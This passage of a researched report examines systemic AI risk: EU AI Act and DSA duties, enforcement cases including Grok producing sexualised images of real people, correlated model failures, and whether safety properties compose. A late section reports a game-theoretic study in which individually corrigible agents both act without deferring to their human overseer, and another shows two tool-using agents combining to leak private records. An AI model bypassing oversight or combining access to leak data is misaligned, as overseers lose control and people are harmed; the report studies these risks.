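Signatories must also look for other systemic risks by listing candidates, analysing the nature and sources of each, and deciding which are systemic. The Code's appendices suggest areas to consider, including discrimination, economic security, the environment, democratic processes and concentration of power. They list possible sources of risk, including the number of business users and end-users, discriminatory bias, and collusion or conflict with other AI systems. They also name characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk, such as growing with the model's reach, setting off chain reactions and being hard to reverse.

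This search could in principle turn up any kind of aggregate harm, but the last step can rule some of it out. Suppose a developer learns that thousands of employers use its newest model to screen applicants, and that the model keeps rejecting the same people. The problem is a candidate because it involves discrimination and economic security. The developer then finds that the risk grows with the model's reach and is hard to reverse for people who have been out of work for a long time. But the developer must also check the risk against the three conditions of Article 3(65), which the Code treats as "essential characteristics". If an older model would have rejected the same people, the developer can conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities and drop it. The vendor in the study by Bommasani and colleagues would not have to search at all, since models that score games are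 not general-purpose.

The safety chapter applies to models rather than to the systems that contain them. Signatories should still consider other software that somebody may foreseeably integrate the model into, which helps address harm from combining the two. The Code also defines a "model" to include all the versions that together make up the risk, so a developer can't divide a risk among ten variants and treat each part as small. It has no similar rule for adding up the risks from different developers' models.

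Under a provision on "similarly safe or safer" models, a developer may reduce its assessment of a new model if the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than one the developer has already found acceptable, and if the developer foresees no materially different ways for harm to occur. This saves effort and makes sense for a single release, but it assesses one model at a time and doesn't account for how many such models are already in use. If each adds a little to the same harm, all of them could pass while the total keeps growing.

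Hacker and colleagues report that the Code's drafters disagreed over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to fundamental rights. The four mandatory risks mostly reflect the first view, and the open search partly accommodates the second. Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers and the AI Office will make much use of the open search to identify harms such as discrimination. That doubt has some support, because the drafting experts asked the Commission to state that it would apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

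### A definition or a choice of priorities?

Hacker and colleagues object that less advanced models can also do widespread damage. They cite image models far from the frontier that people have used to undress others in photographs, and old AI systems in banks that keep failing. They also argue that the market condition suits a law on product safety better than one on harm to rights. An insult to someone's dignity or the slow decline of public debate may have no measurable economic effect.

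They suggest reading "Union market" broadly, as a space that EU law has created and that includes the protection of fundamental rights. The definition gives them some support, since it lists harm to rights as one source of market impact. A provider judging its own model would have little reason to adopt such a broad reading. Still, the market condition probably excludes fewer cases than the link to advanced capabilities does, because most large-scale harm costs somebody money. Biased recruitment software, for example, keeps employers from finding the best workers.

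Hacker and colleagues applied the definition to three harms. They conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies, although the evidence on whether more advanced models are more biased is mixed. Environmental damage also qualifies, because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water. Hallucinations (false statements by chatbots) at best qualify in narrow circumstances, because newer models generally make fewer of them. Chelli and colleagues, whom they cite, measured hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4. But the total number of errors can rise even when the error rate falls. At these rates, if GPT-4 were used twice as much as GPT-3.5, it would produce 45% more false statements.

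The definition's defenders can reply that it reflects a choice to focus the AI Office's limited effort on the handful of developers whose models could help someone build a biological weapon. With a clear numerical threshold, companies know whether the duties apply to them, and small firms avoid the cost of a full assessment. Hacker and colleagues accept these as legitimate reasons to limit the duties to certain providers, but they object to building the limit into the meaning of systemic risk. They think the Act should define the risk by its severity and spread, then state separately which providers have to deal with it.

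The present definition exempts small developers, which is easy to defend. It also allows the largest developers to ignore risks that their models share with less capable ones. Saving enforcement effort is a weaker argument for this, since these companies already have to conduct an assessment. If the definition were wider, reviewers who had to cover every social harm might examine the gravest dangers less closely. But a developer with thousands of business customers is well placed to notice a failure they share, and the present definition gives it little reason to look for one.

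Separating the two questions would not alone be enough, because each provider would still examine its own models and nobody would have to examine the overlap between different providers' models. Hacker and colleagues cite earlier scholars who found that the Act's concepts of risk are limited to the firm or the sector, unlike those used to protect a financial system as a whole.

### Platforms and their effects on society

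The Digital Services Act (DSA) starts from reach instead of capability. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks of their services, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Hacker and colleagues group the risks under four headings:

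- illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors, and physical or mental well-being.

The DSA does not define systemic risk in general terms, and critics say this leaves its meaning open to political pressure and to bargaining by the platforms. But the DSA avoids two restrictions found in the AI Act. Under the DSA, a platform can't dismiss a risk because smaller platforms share it, and nobody has to show an effect on the market. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the DSA is better at identifying systemic risk than the AI Act.

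The DSA now applies directly to AI services. According to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*, the Commission has designated ChatGPT and two other services, bringing the number of companies under the DSA's strictest duties to 28. ChatGPT's provider therefore has to assess harms under the DSA that it could ignore under the AI Act.

A platform must consider how its own design contributes to harm, so the assessment can cover accumulation among its users. For example, on November 6, 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings in a case against TikTok about what it calls the "rabbit hole effect". As Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the concern is that TikTok's *For You* feed keeps recommending similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image to people who have watched such videos before. A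 moderator who checked the videos one by one might find nothing wrong with any of them. The harm comes from the sequence, so a reviewer would have to look at the whole feed to find it.

Article 34 still requires each company to assess only its own platform. If a teenager spends an evening on three companies' apps, each company must assess its own feed, but none has to assess the combined effect of all three. Article 34 is therefore a component-level rule as this report uses the term, although the component, a whole platform, is unusually large.

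### How good are the assessments?

Each platform writes its own risk assessment. Article 37 of the DSA requires an independent audit at least once a year, but the platform hires and pays the auditor. The Commission's findings are better evidence of an assessment's quality, since its investigators can demand internal documents and order their own tests.

The clearest evidence is the case against the shopping platform Temu, because it ended in a final decision. In May 2026 the Commission fined the company €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping and seriously underestimated how often its customers would come across illegal products. It had also failed to examine properly whether its recommendations and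 influencer promotions made the problem worse. When an independent organisation bought and tested products for the Commission, a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had parts that could choke a child.

The Commission has described similar faults in several preliminary findings. It called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence of how many of these children used the platforms. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that the Commission also criticised four pornography sites' assessments.

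A platform can also identify a risk correctly and then do too little about it. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings about scam advertisements that had appeared billions of times on the screens of Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. Meta had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments, according to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Among other measures, the Commission proposed that Meta and banks exchange warnings about suspected scams. This would extend the response modestly beyond a single platform, since banks can see payments that Meta can't.

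Some of the largest platforms have filed assessments year after year that the Commission considers seriously deficient. Meta and TikTok can still contest these findings. The Commission also tends to investigate companies it already suspects, so these cases do not show how good a typical assessment is.

### The Grok case

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs, and Grok posted the results on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated three million sexualised images of women and children in a matter of days, according to a news report published by LexisNexis (2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

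X had a duty to assess such risks in advance. Vergnolle examined X's three annual reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" on the grounds that it had the problem under control. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a system related to it. The dispute shows how a company can narrow a systemic risk assessment by deciding what counts as part of its service or a related system.

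The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26, 2026. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists two main questions, whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok and whether it submitted a special risk assessment before introducing functions with a critical impact on its risk profile. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reported that the Commission did not order immediate measures because X had been adjusting its filters. In mid-January the research group AI Forensics found signs of new safeguards on X, but its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* reports that Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images. The case remained open in early December.

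The AI Act is less clear. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* argues that Grok's reach through X could bring its model under the systemic-risk duties regardless of training compute. It also argues that xAI, by signing the Code's safety chapter, committed to identifying risks from sexual images of children and from intimate images made without consent. The Code's text supports a weaker conclusion. It lists both kinds of image as examples for providers to consider when identifying possible risks, but does not include either among the four mandatory risks. Since much simpler models can also undress people in photographs, xAI could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. The Commission could reply that a better model produces more convincing images with less effort, and so poses a greater risk. In any case, the Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026,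 months after the scandal.

The interaction between the two laws could also have made matters worse. Hacker and colleagues explain that, under Recital 118, the AI Act presumes that the provider of a model built into a very large platform has met its duties if the platform is subject to risk management under the DSA. The presumption does not hold if significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. This avoids duplicate work when the platform's assessment is thorough, but in Grok's case the presumption would have rested on reports that did not assess Grok.

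| Duty | What it required | Result in the Grok case |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, yearly assessment | Assess risks from the service and related systems | Three reports, none of which assessed Grok |
| DSA, special assessment | Assess critical new functions before launch | Under investigation |
| DSA, mitigation | Take effective measures against the risks | X added safeguards after the outcry; under investigation |
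| AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Assess risks specific to advanced capabilities | Doubtful coverage, and no enforcement powers at the time |
| AI Act, ban on sexual-image tools | Keep such systems off the market | Not in force until December 2, 2026 |

No duty prevented the harm, and only the DSA led to a formal case. Hacker and colleagues call the episode a nearly perfect example of the risk that arises when a company combines a model with a platform. The combination increased the damage because X supplied the photographs, the prompts and the audience in one place. But each image also harmed the person in it, regardless of how many others were made, so stronger safeguards in Grok alone would have prevented much of the harm. The AI Act's new ban, which applies to individual systems, addresses that part of the problem directly.

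## How can harm add up when every system passes its own test?

Accumulation and correlated failure can each cause large-scale harm even if no system affects another. Simple arithmetic shows why a test of one system can miss both.

### A failure rate of one in a million

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of a million. Before release, the developer runs 10,000 test conversations and will ship the model only if none of them goes wrong. The model has about a 99% chance of passing (0.999999 to the power of 10,000), and the developer has done nothing wrong. If people then hold a billion conversations a day with it, about 1,000 of them will go wrong every day.

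A test with no failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below some limit. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly reject any value of *p* that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. When *n* is large, the cut-off is close to 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. So 10,000 clean trials rule out failure rates above roughly three in 10,000. A system that passed this test could still fail up to about 300,000 times a day if it handled a billion conversations daily.

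| Test conversations, all without failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures per day at a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 10 |

The rule also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of what users will do. Developers often have good reason not to test that way, since random conversations rarely involve dangerous cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company picks examples likely to draw out bad responses, and that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Such a test finds faults efficiently, but estimating the total from it would also require knowing how often similar cases come up in real use.

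### How often do people in crisis talk to a chatbot?

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of active ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For every 100 million weekly users, these shares come to 70,000, 150,000 and 150,000 people, though some people belong to more than one group.

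These figures measure prevalence and do not show that ChatGPT caused or worsened anybody's crisis. Many people have such symptoms without using a chatbot, and some may turn to one because they are already unwell. Others may have found the conversation helpful. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who do not use it, or follow the same people over time.

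Even the prevalence is uncertain. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. In a million people, a detector that catches 99% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would find 99 of the 100 real cases but also flag 9,999 people without the disease. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and warns that small changes in method can shift the results considerably.

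The accumulated harm depends on how many of these conversations the model handles badly. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real traffic, but it does not give the remaining rate. If we assume, purely for illustration, that 1% of the 150,000 people with suicidal indicators received a seriously inadequate answer, that would be 1,500 people a week. Whatever the real rate is, a near tripling of such conversations would cancel the improvement.

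OpenAI also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for its future models. A review of each new model can then catch some of this harm before release.

### Ten firms that each have a 1% risk

The chance that several firms fail together depends on whether their failures are linked, as well as on how often each firm fails. Suppose ten firms each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in any year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 10^-20. If they all depend on one model and fail exactly when it breaks down, the chance is 1%.

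A small shared cause can produce most of the difference. In the middle row of the table, the shared model has only a 0.1% chance of breaking down each year, and the rest of each firm's risk is independent of the other firms'.

| Source of each firm's risk | One given firm fails | At least one of ten fails | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate causes only | 1% | 9.6% | 10^-20 |
| Mostly separate, with a small shared cause | 1% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
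| One shared model only | 1% | 1% | 1% |

An auditor who visits one firm finds a 1% risk in every row, so no firm-level test can distinguish the cases.

The average number of failures is also the same in every row, at one per decade across the ten firms. Sharing a model even makes years without a failure more common. Correlation is dangerous when ten simultaneous failures do more than ten times the damage of one. Shops can switch to another payment company if one goes down, but if all ten go down, many shops can't take payments at all. Hacker and colleagues call this kind of loss collective harm.

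### How a more accurate algorithm can make hiring worse

A shared model can also cause harm even when it works properly. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modeled two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates using its own recruiters or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms have good reason to adopt the algorithm, yet on average hire worse people than if both had kept their recruiters.

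A second, independent ranking can correct mistakes in the first. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a committee filling two posts. It ranks the candidates and hires the top one. For the second post, it can hire the runner-up, or meet again the next day, rank everyone afresh and hire the best remaining candidate. Under their conditions, meeting again is better on average. Two firms that use the same algorithm don't get this second ranking, so the firm that hires second has to take the runner-up from the first ranking.

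The proof shows how both firms can end up using the algorithm even though both would do better without it. It starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as the recruiters and gradually improves it. At some point, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or its own recruiters. But it would do better if the competitor went back to recruiters, because a less accurate competitor leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore gain by giving up the algorithm together. If the algorithm then becomes slightly more accurate, each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does.

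The result holds only when the algorithm's accuracy is within a certain range. If the algorithm is accurate enough, sharing it works better than using separate recruiters. Raghavan himself is now more sceptical about the dangers of monoculture. He and Hedden cite a proof that, when firms can choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the best possible result is at most twice as good as the one they reach, and they add that the gap can be much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes from a related model that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. These results concern the average quality of matches, so they do not rule out serious harm to particular people.

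### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Buying from different vendors may not protect firms from correlated failure, because models from different companies may not fail independently. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) gave an early reason to doubt that they do. Its component-sharing hypothesis is that models built from the same data or the same underlying model are more likely to produce the same outcomes.

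Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, looked for this pattern in commercial systems from 2020 to 2022. They compared three systems, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, on each of three tasks: recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands and judging whether a text is positive or negative. On one set of 2,000 voice recordings, the systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors were independent. Joint failures were more common than independent errors would predict in all eleven datasets.

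Improving one system did little for the people whom every system failed. On average, cases that both competitors also got wrong made up 27% of the cases a system could have improved on, but only 10% of those it did improve on. Amazon's system for judging texts corrected 303 errors on one dataset in a year, none of them on cases that both other systems had got wrong. A test of Amazon's system alone would have shown only that it had improved.

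Kim and colleagues measured how often language models give the same wrong answer. They used data from two leaderboards, one with 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions and another with 349 models answering 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% for random guesses, and 42% of the time on the second, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often.

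Shared errors also weaken the tests. Developers often use one model to grade another, since people can't read millions of answers. Kim and colleagues found that a grading model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. A developer who used automatic grading to reach the 300 million test conversations in the first table might therefore miss the failures its models share.

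How much of this agreement is surprising depends on how much one expected. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) re-examines the same leaderboards using a statistical model from educational testing, which gives every question a difficulty and every language model an ability. (Garg also worked on the earlier study.) Language models can fail the same questions because those questions are hard, just as two students can fail the hardest questions in an exam without copying from each other. Once Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

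But the adjustment can hide real monoculture. The researchers had to infer a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong, so a blind spot that all the models share looks like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost independent, and the correlation appeared only after they added models from other companies. On the smaller leaderboard, they could not tell whether monoculture was absent or hidden. On the larger one, they found groups of models that seemed to reflect common developers or origins, and concluded that some monoculture exists.

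The cause of the overlap makes no difference to somebody whom every system fails, but it does affect the remedy. If the models share a blind spot, a model with a different origin may help. If the case is hard for any model, buying from another vendor will achieve little, and the firm needs better information or a human expert.

The same caution applies to forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Anyone who treats the three as independent advisers will therefore be overconfident. But a surprising event pushes every sensible forecaster's error in the same direction, so these correlations do not show that the models share a flaw. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

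### Older applicants and ten language models

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on hiring. The researchers gave ten open language models, each from a different company or laboratory, a job vacancy and two candidate profiles, and asked which candidate to interview. They built 760 such cases from real labour-market data, varying the name and graduation date on one profile in each to signal race, sex and age. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. If each model had favoured one of the two candidates at random, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded.

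The researchers tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Exclusion rose from 5.6% of candidates to 17.3%. Most of the increase came from agreement among the models that was unrelated to demographic bias. After post-training, the models' choices depended more on how well a candidate's skills, past job titles and degree matched the vacancy, so ten rejections may be justified for a weak candidate.

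That explanation does not cover age. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones, although the profiles differed only in name and graduation date. Eight of the ten models had shifted against older candidates. In IBM's model, the gap in callback rates grew from zero to ten percentage points. If callbacks average 50%, that gap means rates of 45% for older candidates and 55% for younger ones. The ratio of 0.82 would pass a four-fifths test, so a firm could use the model and pass this check while other firms' models rejected many of the same people.

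Bone and colleagues conclude that auditing models in isolation is not enough. Their experiment supports this, though its size and realism were limited. The models were small enough to run on a single chip, the profiles were much shorter than real résumés, and no employer made a hiring decision. The models also had to choose between two candidates, so one person's exclusion meant another's success, and the 17.3% does not forecast how many people would end up without work.

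### When is a shared model the better choice?

A shared model is easier to test thoroughly. Suppose ten firms can each run 10,000 test conversations. If each firm tests its own model and finds no failures, that puts an upper limit of about three in 10,000 on each model's failure rate. If they all test one shared model and find no failures in 100,000 conversations, the limit falls to about three in 100,000. When someone finds a fault, the developer can also repair it once for everyone. These advantages are greatest when faults are found early and do limited damage before they are repaired.

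Diversity can also reduce accuracy. Suppose that the best available model misses 2% of cancers, while three lesser models each miss 5%. A patient who gets only one reading is better off with the best model. If the patient gets readings from all three lesser models, and the models' errors are independent, all three will miss the cancer in only about one case in 8,000. But real errors overlap. Toups and colleagues often found that the rate at which all three systems failed was about half the error rate of the best of the three. At that ratio, the three lesser models would all miss the same 2.5% of cancers, and the patient would again be better off with the best model.

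Kim and colleagues' simulated job market gave similar results. Firms hired the best people when they all used the newest models, even though those models' errors overlapped more than the errors of randomly chosen models. Sharing one model also helped the applicants who found jobs, since the same people received several offers and could choose among them. The drawback appeared in a simpler simulation without limits on hiring, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were independent.

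Hedden and Raghavan think their point about a fixed number of jobs also roughly applies to loans and college places, but they leave open whether it applies to medicine and criminal justice. The number of correct diagnoses is not fixed, so if every system misses a patient's cancer, no other patient gains, and the patient loses the second opinion that might otherwise have caught it. The case for using diverse systems is therefore stronger in medicine than in hiring. Toups and colleagues found that models for diagnosing skin disease were more uniformly right or wrong on darker skin, but they did not see this pattern in dermatologists. Overall, however, the dermatologists' results overlapped more than the models' did, so relying on people does not guarantee independent opinions either.

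Diversity also helps people discover good options they would otherwise miss. If every recruiter follows one ranking, a good candidate who makes a poor start may never get another chance. Hedden and Raghavan proved, for a simplified problem with two options, that separate groups which learn independently are more likely to identify the better one in the long run. In their simulations, firms that pooled their separate estimates into one shared ranking hired slightly better people than firms that kept their estimates to themselves, and clearly better people than firms that shared a single estimate. Pooling combines the benefits of diverse information with those of a shared model, but it requires competitors to hand over their data, and the pooled ranking can still fail for every firm at once.

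Too much variety among models can also harm individuals. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) describe the opposite worry, that many equally accurate models will give the same person very different results. An applicant's prospects then depend on which model an employer uses. This variety may help someone who can apply to many employers, but it leaves someone who can apply to only one or two exposed to chance. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job if firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely if firms shared a model.

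The case for diversity is strongest when a simultaneous failure would be catastrophic or irreversible, or when an attacker is searching for a weakness that every system shares. Even then, using models from different providers may offer little protection. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how similarly models behave instead of counting their providers. A hospital that buys a second model as a safeguard should run both on the same past cases and count how often they miss the same patients.

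## When do guarantees about parts carry over to the whole?

A property *composes* if a whole has it whenever all of its parts do. Being made of steel composes, because a machine built only from steel parts is a steel machine. Fitting through a door does not, because two sofas that each fit may not fit when bolted together. Some guarantees about parts carry over to the whole only if the number of parts is also limited. If no passenger weighs more than 100 kilograms, a lift that can carry 1,000 kilograms is safe with ten passengers, but the limit on each passenger doesn't guarantee that it is safe with 20.

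An inspector who approves a system because its parts have passed assumes that safe parts make a safe system. Theorists have studied whether several properties that matter in AI carry over from the parts to the whole, and some do so only under strict conditions.

### Two harmless tools and a leak

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a simple proof that combining safe parts can produce an unsafe whole. In Spera's model, a *capability* is something an agent can do, such as search for flights. A *rule* makes a new capability available when all of the rule's preconditions are present. The *closure* of a set of capabilities is everything an agent can reach by starting from that set and applying rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden outcome.

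Suppose one agent has a tool that reads private customer records and another has a tool that posts on a public website. The only rule is that the two capabilities together make a leak possible, and a leak is the only forbidden outcome.

| Starting capabilities | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Read records | Read records | Yes |
| Post publicly | Post publicly | Yes |
| Read records, post publicly | Read records, post publicly, leak records | No |

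An inspector who examined either agent alone would be right to pass it. The failure occurs because the rule has two preconditions. If every rule had only one precondition, each outcome would trace back through a chain of rules to a single starting capability, which would belong to one of the agents. That agent could then reach the outcome alone, so testing each agent separately would be enough.

Spera calls the counterexample intentionally minimal and acknowledges that the underlying fact is old. Security researchers, for instance, have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless permissions into dangerous ones. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods, so Spera has a commercial interest in the subject.

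The paper's claim that better component design cannot fix the problem is too strong. Engineers could build a posting tool that rejects customer data, which would remove the rule that makes the leak possible. A regulator could also ban all agents from posting publicly. That would prevent any group of agents from leaking records this way, but it would also block harmless announcements.

Spera found at least one such joint dependency in 42.6% of 900 task records from two public benchmarks for AI agents that use tools. An automated procedure identified many of these dependencies, and one team processed both benchmarks and had not yet repeated the count on two other benchmarks. More importantly, most joint dependencies are probably harmless. In Spera's example of a trip to Paris, an agent can book a flight only once it has both a price and visa clearance. The 42.6% therefore measures how often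 ordinary tasks have the structure the theorem requires, not how often that structure causes harm.

### Fair advertisers, unfair advertising

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) examines what happens when several fair decision procedures operate together. It mainly uses *individual fairness*, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision have similar chances of a good outcome. For example, two people equally qualified for a job should be equally likely to see an advertisement for it.

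Suppose an employer and a furniture shop compete for the only advertising space on a website. Anna and Beth are equally qualified, so the employer bids for each of them 80% of the time. Anna has just moved house, so the shop bids for her 75% of the time, but for Beth only 25%. Each advertiser is fair by the standard that suits its own product. The shop offers more money, so it wins whenever both bid. Anna therefore sees the job advertisement only 20% of the time (0.25 × 0.8), while Beth sees it 60% (0.75 × 0.8).

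Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks on which people differ, some pair of individually fair procedures becomes unfair when they compete, no matter how ties are settled. They also cite field research by Lambrecht and Tucker, who found that advertising intended to be gender-neutral can reach men and women unevenly because other advertisers compete harder for some groups.

An employer who notices the imbalance may correct it for women overall but not for new mothers. Suppose the competing shop bids mainly for new mothers. The employer sees that too few women are getting its advertisement and bids more for all women. Equal numbers of men and women then get the advertisement, but the extra ones go to women without young children, because the shop still outbids the employer for new mothers. The employer may not even be allowed to collect the data on parenthood that would reveal the remaining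 gap.

The website can solve the problem by first picking one advertiser at random and letting only that advertiser decide whether to show an advertisement. If each advertiser has a 50% chance of being picked, Anna and Beth each see the job advertisement 40% of the time, and neither advertiser has to change its procedure. However, the space stays empty more often. For Anna, it is filled 77.5% of the time instead of 95%.

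Unfairness can also arise when several institutions make the same kind of decision. Suppose two colleges each give one student a 10% chance of admission and a somewhat stronger student a 20% chance. The students' chances of getting into at least one college are 19% and 36%, so the gap grows from ten percentage points to 17. If each college instead gives the students chances of 60% and 70%, the gap shrinks to seven points, because their combined chances are 84% and 91%. Dwork and Ilvento proved more generally that adding another fair college preserves fairness if every student already has at least an even chance of a place somewhere and the new college also gives every student at least an even chance.

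Some apparent failures are harmless. Suppose half the people in group A each have a 50% chance of success and the other half are certain to succeed, while everyone in group B has a 75% chance. Both groups average 75%. If everyone tries twice, the average chance of succeeding at least once is 87.5% in group A and 93.75% in group B. An auditor who compares groups would report a new disparity, even though individuals' chances have moved closer together. Dwork and Ilvento call this kind of failure a technicality.

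### Agents that each accept correction

An AI agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showed in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (AAMAS 2026) that individually corrigible agents may not be corrigible as a group.

They built on an earlier model with a single agent that is unsure whether an action would be good or bad. The agent can act at once, wait for a human to decide, or switch itself off. Waiting is useful because the human knows the action's true value and can stop it if it is harmful, but the human sometimes makes mistakes. The agent counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as either alternative.

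Suppose the agent's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and a higher *β* means that the human makes more mistakes. The agent is corrigible, meaning that it defers to the human, exactly when |*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/2*β*. It can therefore stop deferring if it becomes more confident or if the human makes more mistakes.

Agrawal and colleagues then considered two agents that each control an advertising campaign, while one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other campaign to be worth −0.48. Both *σ* and *β* equal 1, so an agent working alone would defer if its expected value was at most 0.5. If one agent switches itself off, the other prefers waiting, worth 0.49, to launching, worth 0.48.

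The result changes when both campaigns may run and share a budget, so that their joint value is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. If the second agent launches, the first expects −0.10 from launching too and −0.18 from waiting, because the manager might then run only the second campaign. The only stable pair of definite choices is for both agents to launch without asking. (In a stable pair, or Nash equilibrium, neither agent can do better by changing its choice alone.)

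The proof assumes that the agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate, and know each other's beliefs, which never change. It also assumes that a single overseer knows the true value of every option. These are strong assumptions, and real AI agents may not calculate this way. The example also sets each agent's expected value just below the limit of 0.5. Better oversight would help, since a manager who always picked the best available option would make waiting at least as good as acting, whatever the other agent did.

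Corrigibility carries over from individual agents to the group when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. The other agent's contribution is then the same whether the first agent acts or waits, so it cancels out of the comparison. This holds for any number of agents. Agrawal and colleagues call the result "knife-edge" because small departures from addition can break it. Suppose that launching both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15. If the other agent launches, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign expects to add 0.55, which is above the limit, so it launches without asking. But an agent that expects 0.3 would still wait. A designer who can limit how strongly agents affect one another could therefore leave a safety margin.

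In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave a more intuitive example, in which two countries use AI systems to respond to a cyber crisis. Each system prefers to wait if the other waits and to act if the other acts. The situation is stable if both wait or if both act, so the outcome depends on what each system expects the other to do. Testing one system with the other switched off would not reveal the danger. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) cites the paper to support the broader claim that many safety properties do not carry over from agents to groups.

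### Ten private releases

In privacy, a guarantee about the parts can carry over to the whole if its designers plan for it. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) begins with the example of an employer that pays for health insurance and regularly receives counts of how many employees are getting prenatal care. Each count seems harmless, but if the number rises on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that she is pregnant.

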